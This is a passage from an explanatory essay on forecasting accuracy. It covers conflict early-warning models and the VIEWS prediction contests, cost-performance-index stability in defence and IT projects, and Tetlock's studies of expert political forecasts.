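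In their 2021 paper, Mueller and Rauh assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion, and that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and prevents the outbreak one time in four. Intervening before a real outbreak then saves $25 billion on average, so by the cost-loss rule it pays whenever the probability of an outbreak is above 1/25, or 4%. If interventions work only one time in twenty, the threshold is 20%. The cutoffs that minimized costs in their test results were 4.7% and close to 20%, so the model's probabilities were about right in the range where decisions depend on them.

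With the more effective interventions, a policymaker would have acted in about 25 countries a month and saved an estimated $13 trillion from 2005 to 2020, even though only 16% of those interventions would have come before a real outbreak. With the less effective ones, about ten interventions a month would have saved $1 trillion.

These totals depend heavily on the average cost of $100 billion per outbreak, which is hard to defend when a single death counts as an outbreak. The World Bank estimated that Syria's civil war, one of the worst of the period, cost $226 billion in lost output from 2011 to 2016. That figure leaves out much of the damage, but most outbreaks in the data are far smaller than Syria's. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion, the threshold for the more effective interventions would rise from 4% to 40%, a level of risk typical only of countries where fighting has just stopped.

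By this calculation, early action is hardest to justify in long-peaceful countries, where a warning sign needs a likelihood ratio of about 21 to raise a 0.2% risk to 4%. But the calculation counts only the immediate outbreak. Most outbreaks follow an earlier one, so preventing the first may prevent several more.

### Two contests on the real future

Mueller and Rauh already knew what had happened between 2005 and 2020 when they designed their test. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has twice avoided this problem by asking teams to forecast future months.

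Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, report that 15 international teams entered the first contest. Using data up to August 2020, the teams forecast how the number of deaths in conflicts involving a government would change in Africa in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. The minimum standard was a forecast of no change. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, write that most of the first contest's models did worse than this forecast on common measures, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

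The choice of error measure is part of the explanation. Suppose a country has no deaths now, a 90% chance of none next month and a 10% chance of 100. The average outcome is 10 deaths. A forecast of 10 has an average absolute error of 18, compared with 10 for a no-change forecast of zero. But the forecast of 10 has the lower average squared error, at 900 compared with 1,000. One of the contest's measures was based on absolute errors, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong, and every country-level entry did worse on it than the no-change forecast. The independent judges thought this measure favoured the no-change forecast too much, so they ranked the entries by squared error, on which some entries did better than no change.

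According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, a forecast combining the entries was significantly better than the average entry, although the best individual entries were better still.

The teams also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019, a rehearsal period whose outcomes were already known. Errors in those forecasts grew with lead time, though not steadily. In the real contest, most entries forecast March 2021 more accurately than October 2020, though their data ended seven months before March and only two before October. The organisers put this down to chance. The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, broke out in November and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. Violence also rose in Mali and dropped sharply in Mozambique, and these three countries dominated the scores. Most entries missed the October outbreak in Tanzania,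 when Islamic State violence spread from Mozambique. In a single six-month window, a few late shocks can hide the effect of lead time.

The second contest asked for the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024, so the lead times ran from 3 to 14 months. Entries were due by 23 June 2024, a week before the forecast period began (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, preprint). Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. The organisers wanted a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because a single number can't distinguish a small conflict that is certain from a slight risk of a catastrophe. Teams could still submit a single number, which the organisers would convert into a range using the Poisson distribution.

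The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual outcome, and lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error. In the example above, a forecast of zero scores 10 on average, a forecast of 10 deaths scores 18, and the true probabilities score 9. The true probabilities are therefore best under this score, but only 10% better than forecasting zero. In this simple case, the percentage improvement over forecasting zero equals the risk itself. For a country with a 0.2% risk, the improvement is only 0.2%, so a contest scored this way can hardly reward a model for predicting a first outbreak.

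The teams also had to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the interim scores for those years for all the country-level entries. The table shows the three best entries and the four simple benchmarks.

| Forecast | Average score, 2018–2023 (lower is better) |
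|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts | 44.9 |
| Markov model, which estimates how countries move between peace and war | 45.9 |
| ConflictForecast, which uses news topics and conflict history | 47.5 |
| Benchmark: the country's own last 12 months | 49.4 |
| Benchmark: random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 |
| Benchmark: no deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
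| Benchmark: the latest month repeated | 158.2 |

The best entry improved on the 12-month benchmark by 9%, and only 6 of the 16 country-level entries beat that benchmark. Three entries had scores above one million because their models sometimes predicted absurdly large numbers of deaths. Only the Markov model, by Randahl and Vegelius themselves, and ConflictForecast, by a team that included Mueller and Rauh, beat all four benchmarks on all three of the contest's measures.

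The benchmark that repeated the latest month, the closest in this contest to a no-change forecast, did almost three times as badly as a forecast of no deaths anywhere. If a country's latest month is its bloodiest, this benchmark repeats the peak for a year. Spikes in deaths often fade, so forecasters should allow for mean reversion, and a forecast based on the past 12 months does that automatically.

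These interim scores have the same weakness as other tests on past data because the teams knew the outcomes when they submitted their final versions. The small gaps between entries are also hard to interpret. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, entered the part of the contest that divides Africa and the Middle East into small grid cells, where fewer than 0.4% of the monthly values are above zero. Their models beat the benchmarks consistently but by tiny margins. In simulations, they found that margins this small probably reflect sizable differences in quality, because so much of the score comes from cells where nothing happens.

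Hegre and colleagues planned to publish a full evaluation of the real forecasts in autumn 2025. PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) records that the contest closed in 2025 and refers to a public leaderboard for the results, but the article on the contest that it lists among the year's achievements is the one describing the design. The final ranking may reflect one war more than forecasting in general, because the second contest counted raw deaths, whereas the first used logarithms. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which covers 77 countries with at least one death, counts 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, nearly the same period as the contest. Israel and the Palestinian territories came second with 17,427.

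### Is there more to predict?

Mittermaier and colleagues review why some researchers doubt that better data or algorithms will improve conflict forecasts much. Cederman and Weidmann warned in 2017 that data on the risk factors vary widely in quality and that political change can make old patterns misleading. In the same year, Chadefaux questioned how much of conflict is systematic enough to predict.

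The disagreement is partly about whether the missing information exists. If a leader hasn't yet decided whether to attack, no dataset can contain the answer, but if the leader has decided in secret, the information exists and the forecaster can't get it. The same ambiguity arose in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), which modeled wars between states. Its best model used only the past pattern of conflicts, and even that model's accuracy was disappointing. Adding explanatory variables usually made the predictions worse. The results did not show whether conflict is mostly noise or researchers had overlooked a major cause. Either way, someone who has to act on a forecast now would experience the decisive event as a late shock.

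In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025), Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that the most reliable forecasts often come from simple models that use only recent violence, and that such models suit a field with few events and fast-changing conditions. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) partly supports this. Its model, HydraNet, uses only past violence and beat an earlier VIEWS model with many more inputs on the main measure. But HydraNet is complex, and both models clearly beat the no-change forecast on every measure except the Brier score, so the past contains more information than the latest level of violence.

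Relying on recent violence works only in countries that have had some. Preventing first outbreaks requires another kind of signal, and the news was the best one in these tests.

Forecasters also disagree about how far ahead forecasts are useful. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares ShapeFinder with VIEWS forecasts that run 36 months ahead, but tests ShapeFinder over six months because 12 months probably exceeds what this kind of model can reliably predict. Yet ShapeFinder led the second contest's interim table at lead times of up to 14 months. These findings are compatible if long-range forecasts mostly identify which countries will be violent, not when violence will rise or fall. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when conflict will erupt.

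A model that passes an out-of-sample test can also lose accuracy afterwards, because later years may not resemble the test years. Bowlsby and colleagues found in 2020 that a model of political instability had become less accurate over time. They concluded that the causes of instability probably change, so researchers need to keep revising and retesting their models.

Users may be slow to notice the decline. With 190 countries and a 2% base rate, about four civil wars start each year. A model that catches 90% of them will catch three or four a year, and one that has fallen to 60% will catch two or three. Chance could hide that difference for years, even though the model would be issuing 17 warnings for each war it caught, up from 12.

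### Warnings that prevent the war

All these tests count a warning as an error if no violence follows. Mueller and Rauh give the example of Lesotho, where their model showed a heightened risk during the political crisis of 2014. Gunfire on 30 August prompted talk of a coup attempt, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the source of their death counts, recorded no outbreak. Mueller and Rauh class this as a forecast failure. The death count can't show whether the model overstated the danger or somebody defused it.

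Researchers would need to know who acted on which warning to sort such cases, but they usually don't. PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, partly for internal planning, but that it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. Mueller and Rauh assume that risks don't react to forecasts, but acknowledge that this may be false. A published warning could calm a crisis, or worsen it if, for example, armed groups prepare for the predicted war.

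But prevention probably can't explain most false alarms. In the table of 1,000 country-years, 196 warnings were followed by no war and 20 wars started. If prevention explained even half of those false alarms, governments and mediators would have stopped 98 wars while 20 went ahead. That is hard to believe when, as Mueller and Rauh describe, most attention goes to countries where violence has already begun. If governments and mediators had stopped six wars, 24 of the 214 warnings would have pointed to a real danger, raising the share from 8% to 11%.

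The more serious damage may be to the next model, because successful mediation can make a good warning sign look uninformative. A model trained on the resulting data will treat the sign as harmless. If mediators rely on that model and don't intervene, wars they could have prevented will break out.

Automatic funding rules could help researchers tell bad warnings from those that led to successful prevention. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a protocol that would build VIEWS forecasts into decisions about early funding for food crises. If the protocol released money whenever a score passed a fixed threshold, researchers could compare countries just above the threshold with countries just below it. Both groups would face almost the same risk but only one would get help, so a difference in later violence would measure the effect of that help. Because there are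 few wars a year and few countries near any threshold, a clear answer would take many years.

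## Project records: what early cost data say about final cost

Large projects leave much better records than wars. A contractor building a warship or a refinery reports its costs every month, and researchers can later compare each report with the final cost. Unlike polls and risk scores, cost reports also measure part of the outcome itself, because the money already spent on a half-built ship is part of its final cost.

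Many project managers read these reports through earned value management, which the US government introduced in the 1960s. Before work starts, the contractor divides the project into tasks and gives each one a budget. The earned value on any date is the total budget for the work completed so far, whatever that work really cost. Dividing it by the actual cost gives the cost performance index, or CPI:

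CPI = budgeted value of the work done / actual cost of the work done

Suppose a project with a budget of 100 million has completed 20% of its work for 25 million. That work was budgeted at 20 million, so the cost performance index (CPI) is 20 / 25, or 0.8. If the rest of the work overruns at the same rate, the final cost will be 100 / 0.8, or 125 million.

*Empirical Study of Relationship Between Cost Performance Index Stability and Project Cost* (Amini Khafri, Dawson-Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists other common formulas, which give different answers. The optimistic formula assumes that the remaining work will cost the budgeted amount, for a total of 105 million. A formula that also accounts for delay gives 136 million if the project has completed only 90% of the work scheduled by that date.

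Both forecasts use the same report. The 105 million forecast assumes the 5 million overrun was a single shock, so each extra million of early overrun adds one million to the final cost. The 125 million forecast assumes the overrun is typical of the contractor's work, so each extra million adds five. In the terms used for polls, the slopes are 1 and 5. Choosing between the forecasts requires knowing whether the first fifth of a project resembles the rest.

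### The 20% rule

Training guides and handbooks have long stated that the CPI barely changes once a project is 20% complete. The idea drew attention after Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the A-12, a stealth bomber for the US Navy, in January 1991. He complained that nobody could tell him its final cost. When the project was 48% complete, its CPI was 0.76. The contractors would have had to become nearly twice as efficient to finish on budget, yet both they and the Navy's programme manager still supported cost estimates much lower than the CPI implied.

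In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise tested the stability of the cost performance index on 155 US defence contracts from 44 programmes, which ranged from torpedoes to satellites. They called the index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then on were less than 0.20 apart. By this definition, the index was stable from 20% complete on 134 contracts (86%).

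Christensen and Templin (2002) explain in *EAC Evaluation Methods* that people usually misread the result as meaning that the final CPI would be within 0.10 of its value at 20% completion. People also wrongly recalled that every contract in the 1993 sample had passed, when 21 had failed.

An index can stay within a range of 0.20 and still change by more than 0.10. For example, an index that slides from 0.80 to 0.62 has a range of 0.18, so it passes the 1993 test. For the 100 million project, the popular rule gives a final cost between 111 and 143 million, while the 1993 test allows a final cost from just over 100 to just under 167 million.

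Christensen and Templin then tested the popular version on 240 contracts. Between 20% complete and the last available report, the CPI changed by an average of 0.085 in the 147 contracts that finished before the end of 1991, 0.067 in the 52 that started after that date, and 0.117 in the 41 that were under way at the time. They concluded that the rule mostly held, because the average change in the two larger groups was significantly below 0.10. But even with an average of 0.085, many individual contracts could have moved by much more, which matters to a manager forecasting a single contract.

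### What later tests found

Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, examined 209 contracts that ran between 1987 and 2012. They counted how many contracts met each of the two definitions at every stage, instead of averaging across contracts. Under the popular definition, the CPI had to be within 0.10 of its final value at that stage and at every later checkpoint.

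| Work completed | Contracts whose later CPI values stayed within a range of 0.20 | Contracts whose CPI was within 0.10 of its final value from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 40% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 35% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | 89% |
| 85% | 99% | 99% |

Although the older result holds up almost exactly, the rule people drew from it does not. A manager who quotes a final cost of 111 to 143 million at 20% complete could be wrong for up to 44% of contracts like these.

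Even this sample is easier to predict than contracts in general. Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts and removed 165 whose managers had adopted a new budget above the original target partway through, which restarts all the measurements. Earlier defence studies also excluded such contracts. Petter and colleagues cite research by Kristine Thickstun, who found no way to predict which contracts will need a new budget. These budget changes are probably among the worst late shocks in the field, and the published stability figures describe only contracts that avoided them.

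The rule that a project's cost performance index (CPI) settles by the time the work is 20% complete holds less well outside defence. Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael reported in 2008 on 45 small construction and technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, where the CPI often didn't settle until the work was more than 80% complete. Amini Khafri and colleagues studied 35 industrial construction projects that one company ran in Alberta, which lasted seven months on average. None of the projects had a settled CPI by the 20% mark, and in 43% of them it never settled. A seven-month project produces only about seven monthly reports, so one late invoice or unapproved change can move the index a long way.

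Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, studied 136 environmental clean-up projects for a US federal agency. The median project's index settled when the project was 41% complete, meaning that every later reading stayed within 0.10 of the reading at that point. The index first came within 0.10 of its final value at a median of 12% complete, but it can pass close to that value early and then move away. Projects with budgets of at least $100 million typically settled at 19% complete, and smaller ones at 60%. Clayson and his colleagues tested dozens of possible explanations, so some of their weaker findings are probably due to chance, but the difference between large and small projects is too big for that.

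All these tests measure when the index becomes reliable for the typical project. *What CPI = 0.85 Really Means* (2019), by Byung-Cheol Kim and Jeffrey Pinto, instead estimates the probability of an overrun given a single reading. A CPI of 0.85 at 20% complete can mean a probability from 54% to 100%, depending on how well cost data predict later costs in that kind of project.

The low end is plausible even for a project that is already well over budget. At a CPI of 0.85, a 100 million project has spent 23.5 million on work budgeted at 20 million, but it can still finish on budget if the remaining work comes in 4.4% under its budget. If early performance doesn't predict later performance, the chance of that is only slightly below 50%. Where a contractor's efficiency rarely changes, the same CPI is close to conclusive evidence of a final overrun.

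The most pessimistic defence result comes from long projects. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) followed 27 US development efforts that lasted at least five years. With each of the usual formulas, forecasts of the final cost were on average more than 10% off until the work was about 70% complete. A 1996 study by Christensen had put that point at about 50% for the CPI formula, and *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts* (2019) put it at 55%, but both also covered production contracts, which are more predictable than development.

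A project with a steady CPI has spent 70% of its final cost when it is 70% complete. A forecast that becomes reliable only then can help with arranging the remaining funds, but it comes too late to help decide whether to build.

### Why the index settles

Some of the CPI's stability comes from how it is calculated. The CPI covers all work since the start, so each new month counts for less as the total grows, and a drop in efficiency lowers the CPI less the later it comes. Suppose a contractor's efficiency has been 0.8 so far and drops to 0.6 for the rest of the project. The final CPI is 0.63 if the drop comes at 20% complete, 0.69 if it comes at 50%, and 0.75 if it comes at 80%.

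Christensen and Heise wrote in 1993 that the index stabilises "largely because it is a cumulative index". They also calculated a CPI for separate periods and found that contractors' efficiency kept varying while the cumulative index was stable. After the halfway point, the cumulative index was stable in 153 of 155 contracts, but an index covering six months at a time was stable in only 50, and one covering three months in only 10.

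Simulations give similar results. *Comparison of the Stability and Accuracy of Deterministic Project Cost Prediction Methods* (2023) cites an earlier study of simulated projects in which the cost performance index (CPI) stabilized after 38% of the work. Simulated projects have no managers or optimistic bidders, so a stable CPI in a simulation is not evidence about either. The 2023 study itself tested 30 forecasting formulas on 4,100 simulated projects and found that the simplest were the most accurate and stable.

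The index still has some value despite this, because the final cost is cumulative too. Suppose each tenth of a project had its own cost surprise, unrelated to the others and equally variable. The overrun at 20% complete would then account for a fifth of the variance in final overruns (an R² of 0.20), and the overrun at 70% for seven tenths. The correct forecast for the example project would be 105 million. Multiplying the overrun by five would require evidence that poor performance continues.

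### Early overruns rarely shrink

There is some evidence that early cost overruns predict final ones. *Forecasting the final cost and schedule results* (Fleming and Koppelman, 1996) reports that, in more than 700 major US defence contracts since 1977, once a contract was 15% complete, its final overrun was never smaller than its overrun to date, and was also larger as a percentage. The proposed explanation is that someone who underestimated the near-term work is unlikely to have estimated the later work any better.

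"Never" is too strong as a general rule, and Fleming and Koppelman list reasons for caution. All the contracts were for major weapons and similar systems, and in most of them the government reimbursed the contractor's costs, which weakens the pressure to recover. Fleming and Koppelman also thought aggressive management could change the outcome. Some of the clean-up projects in the study by Clayson and his colleagues finished more than 10% under budget, and these typically took until 72% complete to settle, so large savings can also become clear late in a project.

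The averages reported by Christensen and Templin allow a rough check of the multiplying formula. If efficiency stays constant, an overrun in dollars at 20% complete should grow fivefold by the end. In contracts that finished before 1992, the average overrun grew from $0.8 million to $12.2 million, about fifteenfold. In those that started later, it grew from $3.0 million to $15.8 million, close to fivefold. In contracts that straddled the two periods, it grew from $3.4 million to $120.8 million. A few very large overruns must account for much of the last figure, because the standard deviation is $465 million.

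On average, the CPI forecast was about right for the newer contracts and much too low for the others. Christensen and Templin advise treating it as a lower bound on final cost, and Vuu and colleagues also found that it was below the final cost for most of a project's life.

However, a growing average overrun doesn't show that the contracts with the worst early overruns ended worst. Perhaps every contractor bid too low, and costs would have risen on all the contracts whatever their early reports showed. In that case, the forecaster should add a fixed amount to every forecast and give less weight to the early CPI. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing each contract's early and final figures. Michael Popp did something like this in an internal US defence study in 1996. As Clayson and his colleagues describe it, the CPI at 70% to 80% complete correlated almost perfectly with the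 final CPI, and the CPI at 10% to 20% differed most from it. That suggests the early CPI carries some information about the individual contract, but less than the 20% rule implies.

### Overruns that arrive late

Early data can also miss cost growth that comes late in a project. *Risk in Business* (2022), an issue of the US Defense Acquisition University's research journal, summarises Gregory Brown's study of 21 completed aircraft development programmes. On average, 85% of their cost growth came in the second half of the planned schedule. Brown recommends holding most of the reserve money for that period.

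Some of this late growth must come from real shocks, such as a failed flight test, but some is probably bad news that people already had. The Navy's inquiry into the A-12 blamed an "abiding cultural problem", and Christensen and Templin add that programme managers don't always tolerate an accurate estimate when it might threaten their funding. An overrun that appears in the official estimate in year six may have been visible in the CPI in year two. The finance ministry sees both kinds as late shocks. A better forecasting formula would help only with the second kind, and only if managers were willing to report its results.

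Information technology projects have the most extreme overruns in these records. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that cost $130 million and took 35 months on average. The typical project had no cost overrun, though projects took 24% longer than planned.

Extreme overruns are the main danger in IT projects. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and concluded that their overruns follow a power law, the heavy-tailed pattern found in war deaths. In a later clarification, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects with cost data had an overrun value above 1, and 495 had one above 2. These values are almost certainly final cost divided by estimated cost. Otherwise, 40% of the projects would have more than doubled in cost, which is hard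 to reconcile with a typical project staying on budget. If so, 40% of projects went over budget and 11% cost more than twice the estimate.

Of the projects that went over budget, 26.5% cost more than twice their estimate. Under a power law, the same fraction applies at each further doubling, so if that pattern held, roughly one in 36 of all projects would cost more than four times its estimate. A bell curve fitted to the same two counts, of projects over budget and projects over twice their estimate, puts that chance at about one in 1,700. Managers who assume a bell curve will expect little further overrun from a project already at 1.5 times its budget, when it has a serious chance of costing much more.

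### Starting from similar projects

Planners can use records like these to forecast a project's cost before it has any cost reports. Reference class forecasting sets aside the plan's details at first and looks at how far similar past projects ended up from their estimates. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that planners focus on the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who co-wrote the IT studies, turned the idea into a method for large projects.

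A planner estimating the final cost of a 100 million IT project would start from the records of 4,677 past IT projects, which put the chance of going over budget at 40%. A reserve that brings the total to 200 million would cover the final cost in about 89% of cases. The planner can then use early cost reports to update the 40% figure. If a low cost performance index (CPI) at 20% complete is three times as likely in projects that end over budget as in others, observing one raises the probability of an overrun from 40% to 67%.

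Tests of reference class forecasting have given encouraging but mixed results. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with earned value formulas and simulation on real projects, and it forecast both cost and time best. In 2017 they combined it with earned value and a method that gives recent performance more weight. The 2023 simulation study describes that combination as potentially more accurate and stable than the plain CPI forecast, but notes that Batselier and Vanhoucke used only one measure of accuracy. According to Amini Khafri and colleagues, Savas Bayram and Saad Al-Jibouri compared reference class forecasting with four other methods on building projects and concluded that no single method was best for everything.

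Critics such as the engineering researcher Peter Love argue that many past cost overruns reflect changes in what a project includes between an early estimate and the signed contract. Adding two stations to a railway raises its cost, but that doesn't mean the original estimate was wrong. If these critics are right, adding a standard percentage to every budget corrects for an error that planners didn't make. Contractors and agencies may also spend whatever the larger budget allows, so the higher forecast could itself raise the final cost.

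Another weakness is that the method doesn't determine which reference class to use. A tax agency replacing its payment system could compare it with all IT projects, with public-sector ones, or with the eight payment systems that its neighbours have replaced. The largest group may be too different to be relevant, and the closest is too small to show how often a project costs four times its estimate.

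Judgment about the particular project can also make forecasts much more accurate. The Alberta company's own forecasts combined expert opinion with details such as unapproved changes and materials on order. For projects whose CPI never settled, their average error was less than half that of the CPI formula (0.64 against 1.48, on a scale that hides the company's true figures). Amini Khafri and colleagues did not compare these forecasts with a reference class, so the best way to combine the two remains unclear.

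In 2012 the Hong Kong government's Development Bureau, which oversees public works, commissioned a study of reference class forecasting that compared 25 road projects with 863 similar ones. The bureau has since built the Project Surveillance System, which uses machine learning on project records to flag public works that are likely to run late or over budget, so that officials can look at them while there is still time to make changes.

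A system like this has an easier task than a conflict forecast because overruns are common. If a cost model had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the civil war model described earlier, and 40% of projects went over budget, 75% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 8% for civil wars. If it instead warned of projects more than doubling in cost, at a base rate of 11%, 35% of its warnings would be correct. Reviewing a project's accounts also costs little compared with mediating in a civil war, so a bureau can afford many false alarms.

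As with conflict warnings, the tool would look less accurate if project teams acted on its warnings and prevented cost overruns. A bureau could address this by withholding a random sample of the less serious warnings from project teams, then comparing the outcomes of those projects with those of projects whose teams received similar warnings.

### Spending can't be undone

Early data are more useful here than in politics because much of what they record is permanent. If a project has spent 62.5 million by the halfway point, its final cost can't be lower than that. *The CPI Stability Myth*, by the project-management consultancy Mosaic Projects, makes the same point about tasks. Once a team closes a task, its cost can't change, and perhaps 40% of tasks are closed by the halfway stage.

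An early cost report is like a partial count on election night. It includes money already spent, which later events can't change, just as the remaining ballots can change the result but not the votes already counted. A poll lead has no such fixed part. When the Canadian Conservatives led by 24 points in January 2025, nobody had voted yet, and every supporter could still choose differently in April.

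Early cost data can mislead in the same way as early election returns. The first districts to report may be rural ones that favour one party, and the first fifth of a project may be unusually simple. A manager learns little from excavating a site about how long it will take to make signalling software work with new trains. If the hard tasks come last, the cost performance index (CPI) will look good until they start, and a steady CPI at 20% completion will reflect only the easy work.

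After spending 100 million on a tunnel, a government will usually pay another 50 million to finish it, because an unfinished tunnel is worth almost nothing. A late shock therefore tends to raise the final cost rather than end the project. The option to stop is worth most in the first fifth of the work, when the cost data are least reliable.

### Missing projects and self-reported progress

Cancelled projects drop out of these samples. Petter and colleagues kept only contracts that were at least 85% complete by 2012, and Christensen and Templin required a report from after the 80% point. The A-12, which made the subject famous, was about half complete when Cheney cancelled it, so neither sample could have included it. If governments tend to cancel the projects with the worst prospects, the surviving records understate how far costs would have risen and make early overruns look less dangerous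 than they are.

Many contractors also stop reporting once a project is 80% complete, so the "final" CPI is often the last one available. The last fifth of the work has little effect on a cumulative index, but it can include the testing and repairs that expose hidden faults.

A more serious problem is that the contractor reports its own progress. Accountants can check how much money a project has spent, but someone has to judge how much of a half-written program is finished. Suppose the contractor in the opening example reports that the work is 20% complete when it is only 16% complete. The real CPI is 0.64, and the forecast should be 156 million instead of 125 million. Nobody outside the project will see the difference until the missing work has to be done. The US government requires large defence contractors to run approved tracking systems, but Christensen and Templin note that approval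 has sometimes taken more than a year, and that data from before a project is 20% complete are missing or unreliable. Christensen and Heise warn that in organisations that punish bad news, people report optimistic figures and suppress the others. An index built on such reports can stay steady for years and then fall when someone tests the product.

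## Expert forecasts scored by how far ahead they looked

Political commentators' mistakes are seldom exposed, because few of them give numerical forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock got experts to do so in a project that ran for almost 20 years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a review of the sequel, *Superforecasting*, he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 people in fields such as political science, economics and journalism.

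As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For economic growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Researchers can score these probabilities against what happened and compare the scores with those of forecasts that need no expertise, such as an equal split or the past frequency of each outcome.

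About 15% of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway. Simple algorithms forecast better than the experts did, and non-experts forecast worse, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

Experts answered questions about one, three or five years ahead, and their accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recall that the rate of decline depended on the region, the period and the subject. Experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and they barely outperformed experts from other fields. The book did not show that experts do no better than chance or that forecasting beyond five years is futile, though reviewers often read it that way. It had no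 data on forecasts beyond five years.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also run small side studies in 1988 and 1997 that asked for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these questions resolved in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives a long-range forecaster a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland because the answers were obvious.

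The table shows the average Brier score at each of the three lead times; lower scores are better. The last row is calculated from the number of events that occurred.

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| No change anywhere | about 0.08 | about 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat everyone else. Specialists in borders did no better than the others, though both groups beat forecasts based on the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1997.

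The forecasters' error grew with lead time by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders, which adds 0.04 and 0.10 between 5 and 25 years. A good score at five years mostly reflects how little happens in that time. From 5 to 25 years out, the error of a no-change forecast for nuclear weapons rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, because more countries had time to change. The forecasters' lead over the no-change forecast therefore grew, even though their own error also rose.

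Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the result for nuclear specialists rests on three countries. Because the questions overlapped, these three account for all ten positive outcomes among the 126 combinations of country, survey year and lead time, and Pakistan alone accounts for five. The statistical tests treat the 126 combinations as separate cases, so they make the specialists' edge look more certain than it is.

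Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' edge would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. One late shock could therefore have changed who was judged the better forecaster.

### Small steps over a few months

Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with shorter-range questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most asked about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Each season it named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".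 AI Impacts reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so on these questions skill mattered more than 200 days of extra news.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their estimates on 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. On average, forecasters made two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points. In general, the best forecasters made small, frequent changes, and the worst made large, rare ones.

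People who updated in small steps were already more accurate in their first forecast, so they had less to correct. This suggests that the small steps were not what made them accurate. People who updated often were no better than others at the start but were better by the end, presumably because they kept up with the news. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger and smaller steps. Steps 20% to 30% larger would have improved the final scores by only 0.3%. On average, these forecasters reacted almost exactly as much as they should have, unlike the people in the laboratory experiments.

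The best causal evidence comes from training. The project randomly assigned about half its forecasters to an hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and updating, which improved their accuracy by 8% to 10%. The trained forecasters also updated more often and in smaller steps, according to two of the researchers' later accounts, including one in Scientific American.

These habits suit questions where news arrives in small pieces. The tournament's questions had a median length of 81 days and answers between 10% and 90%, so few were like Canada in 2025, where a forecaster who moved 11 points at a time would have needed eight or nine steps to get from 1% to 98%.

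### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

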